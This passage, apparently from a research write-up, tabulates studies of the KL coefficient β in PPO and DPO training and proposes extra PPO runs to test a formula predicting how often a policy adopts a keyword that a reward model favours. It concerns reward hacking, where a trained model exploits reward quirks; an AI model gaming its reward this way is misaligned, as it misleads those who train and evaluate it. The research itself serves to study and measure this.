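|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 0 and 0.01 | Not measured | Not measured | Agrees in direction |
| Blagoev and colleagues | 0, 0.01 and 0.1 | Zero among correct answers | Not measured | Trains on a different objective |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Varied around a default of 0.1 | Not measured | Not measured | Agrees in direction |
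| Huang and colleagues | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | None planted | Not measured | Agrees in direction, with smaller shifts than predicted |
| Hahm and colleagues | 0.001 for PPO, 0.1 for DPO | 0.61 on matched pairs | 19.4% | Agrees, but β not varied |
| Hillel and colleagues | 0.1 | Not measured | 5% and 34% in two-option questions | Agrees, but β not varied |

A few more PPO runs could turn the keyword experiment into a proper test of the formula. The starting model uses the keyword so often that reweighting its samples by exp(r/β) would reliably predict the result for each coefficient, including the effect of quality. If we count only the keyword's gap of 0.61, the formula predicts a keyword rate of 25% at β = 2, 31% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 84% at β = 0.2. Each run would have to continue until the rate stopped changing.
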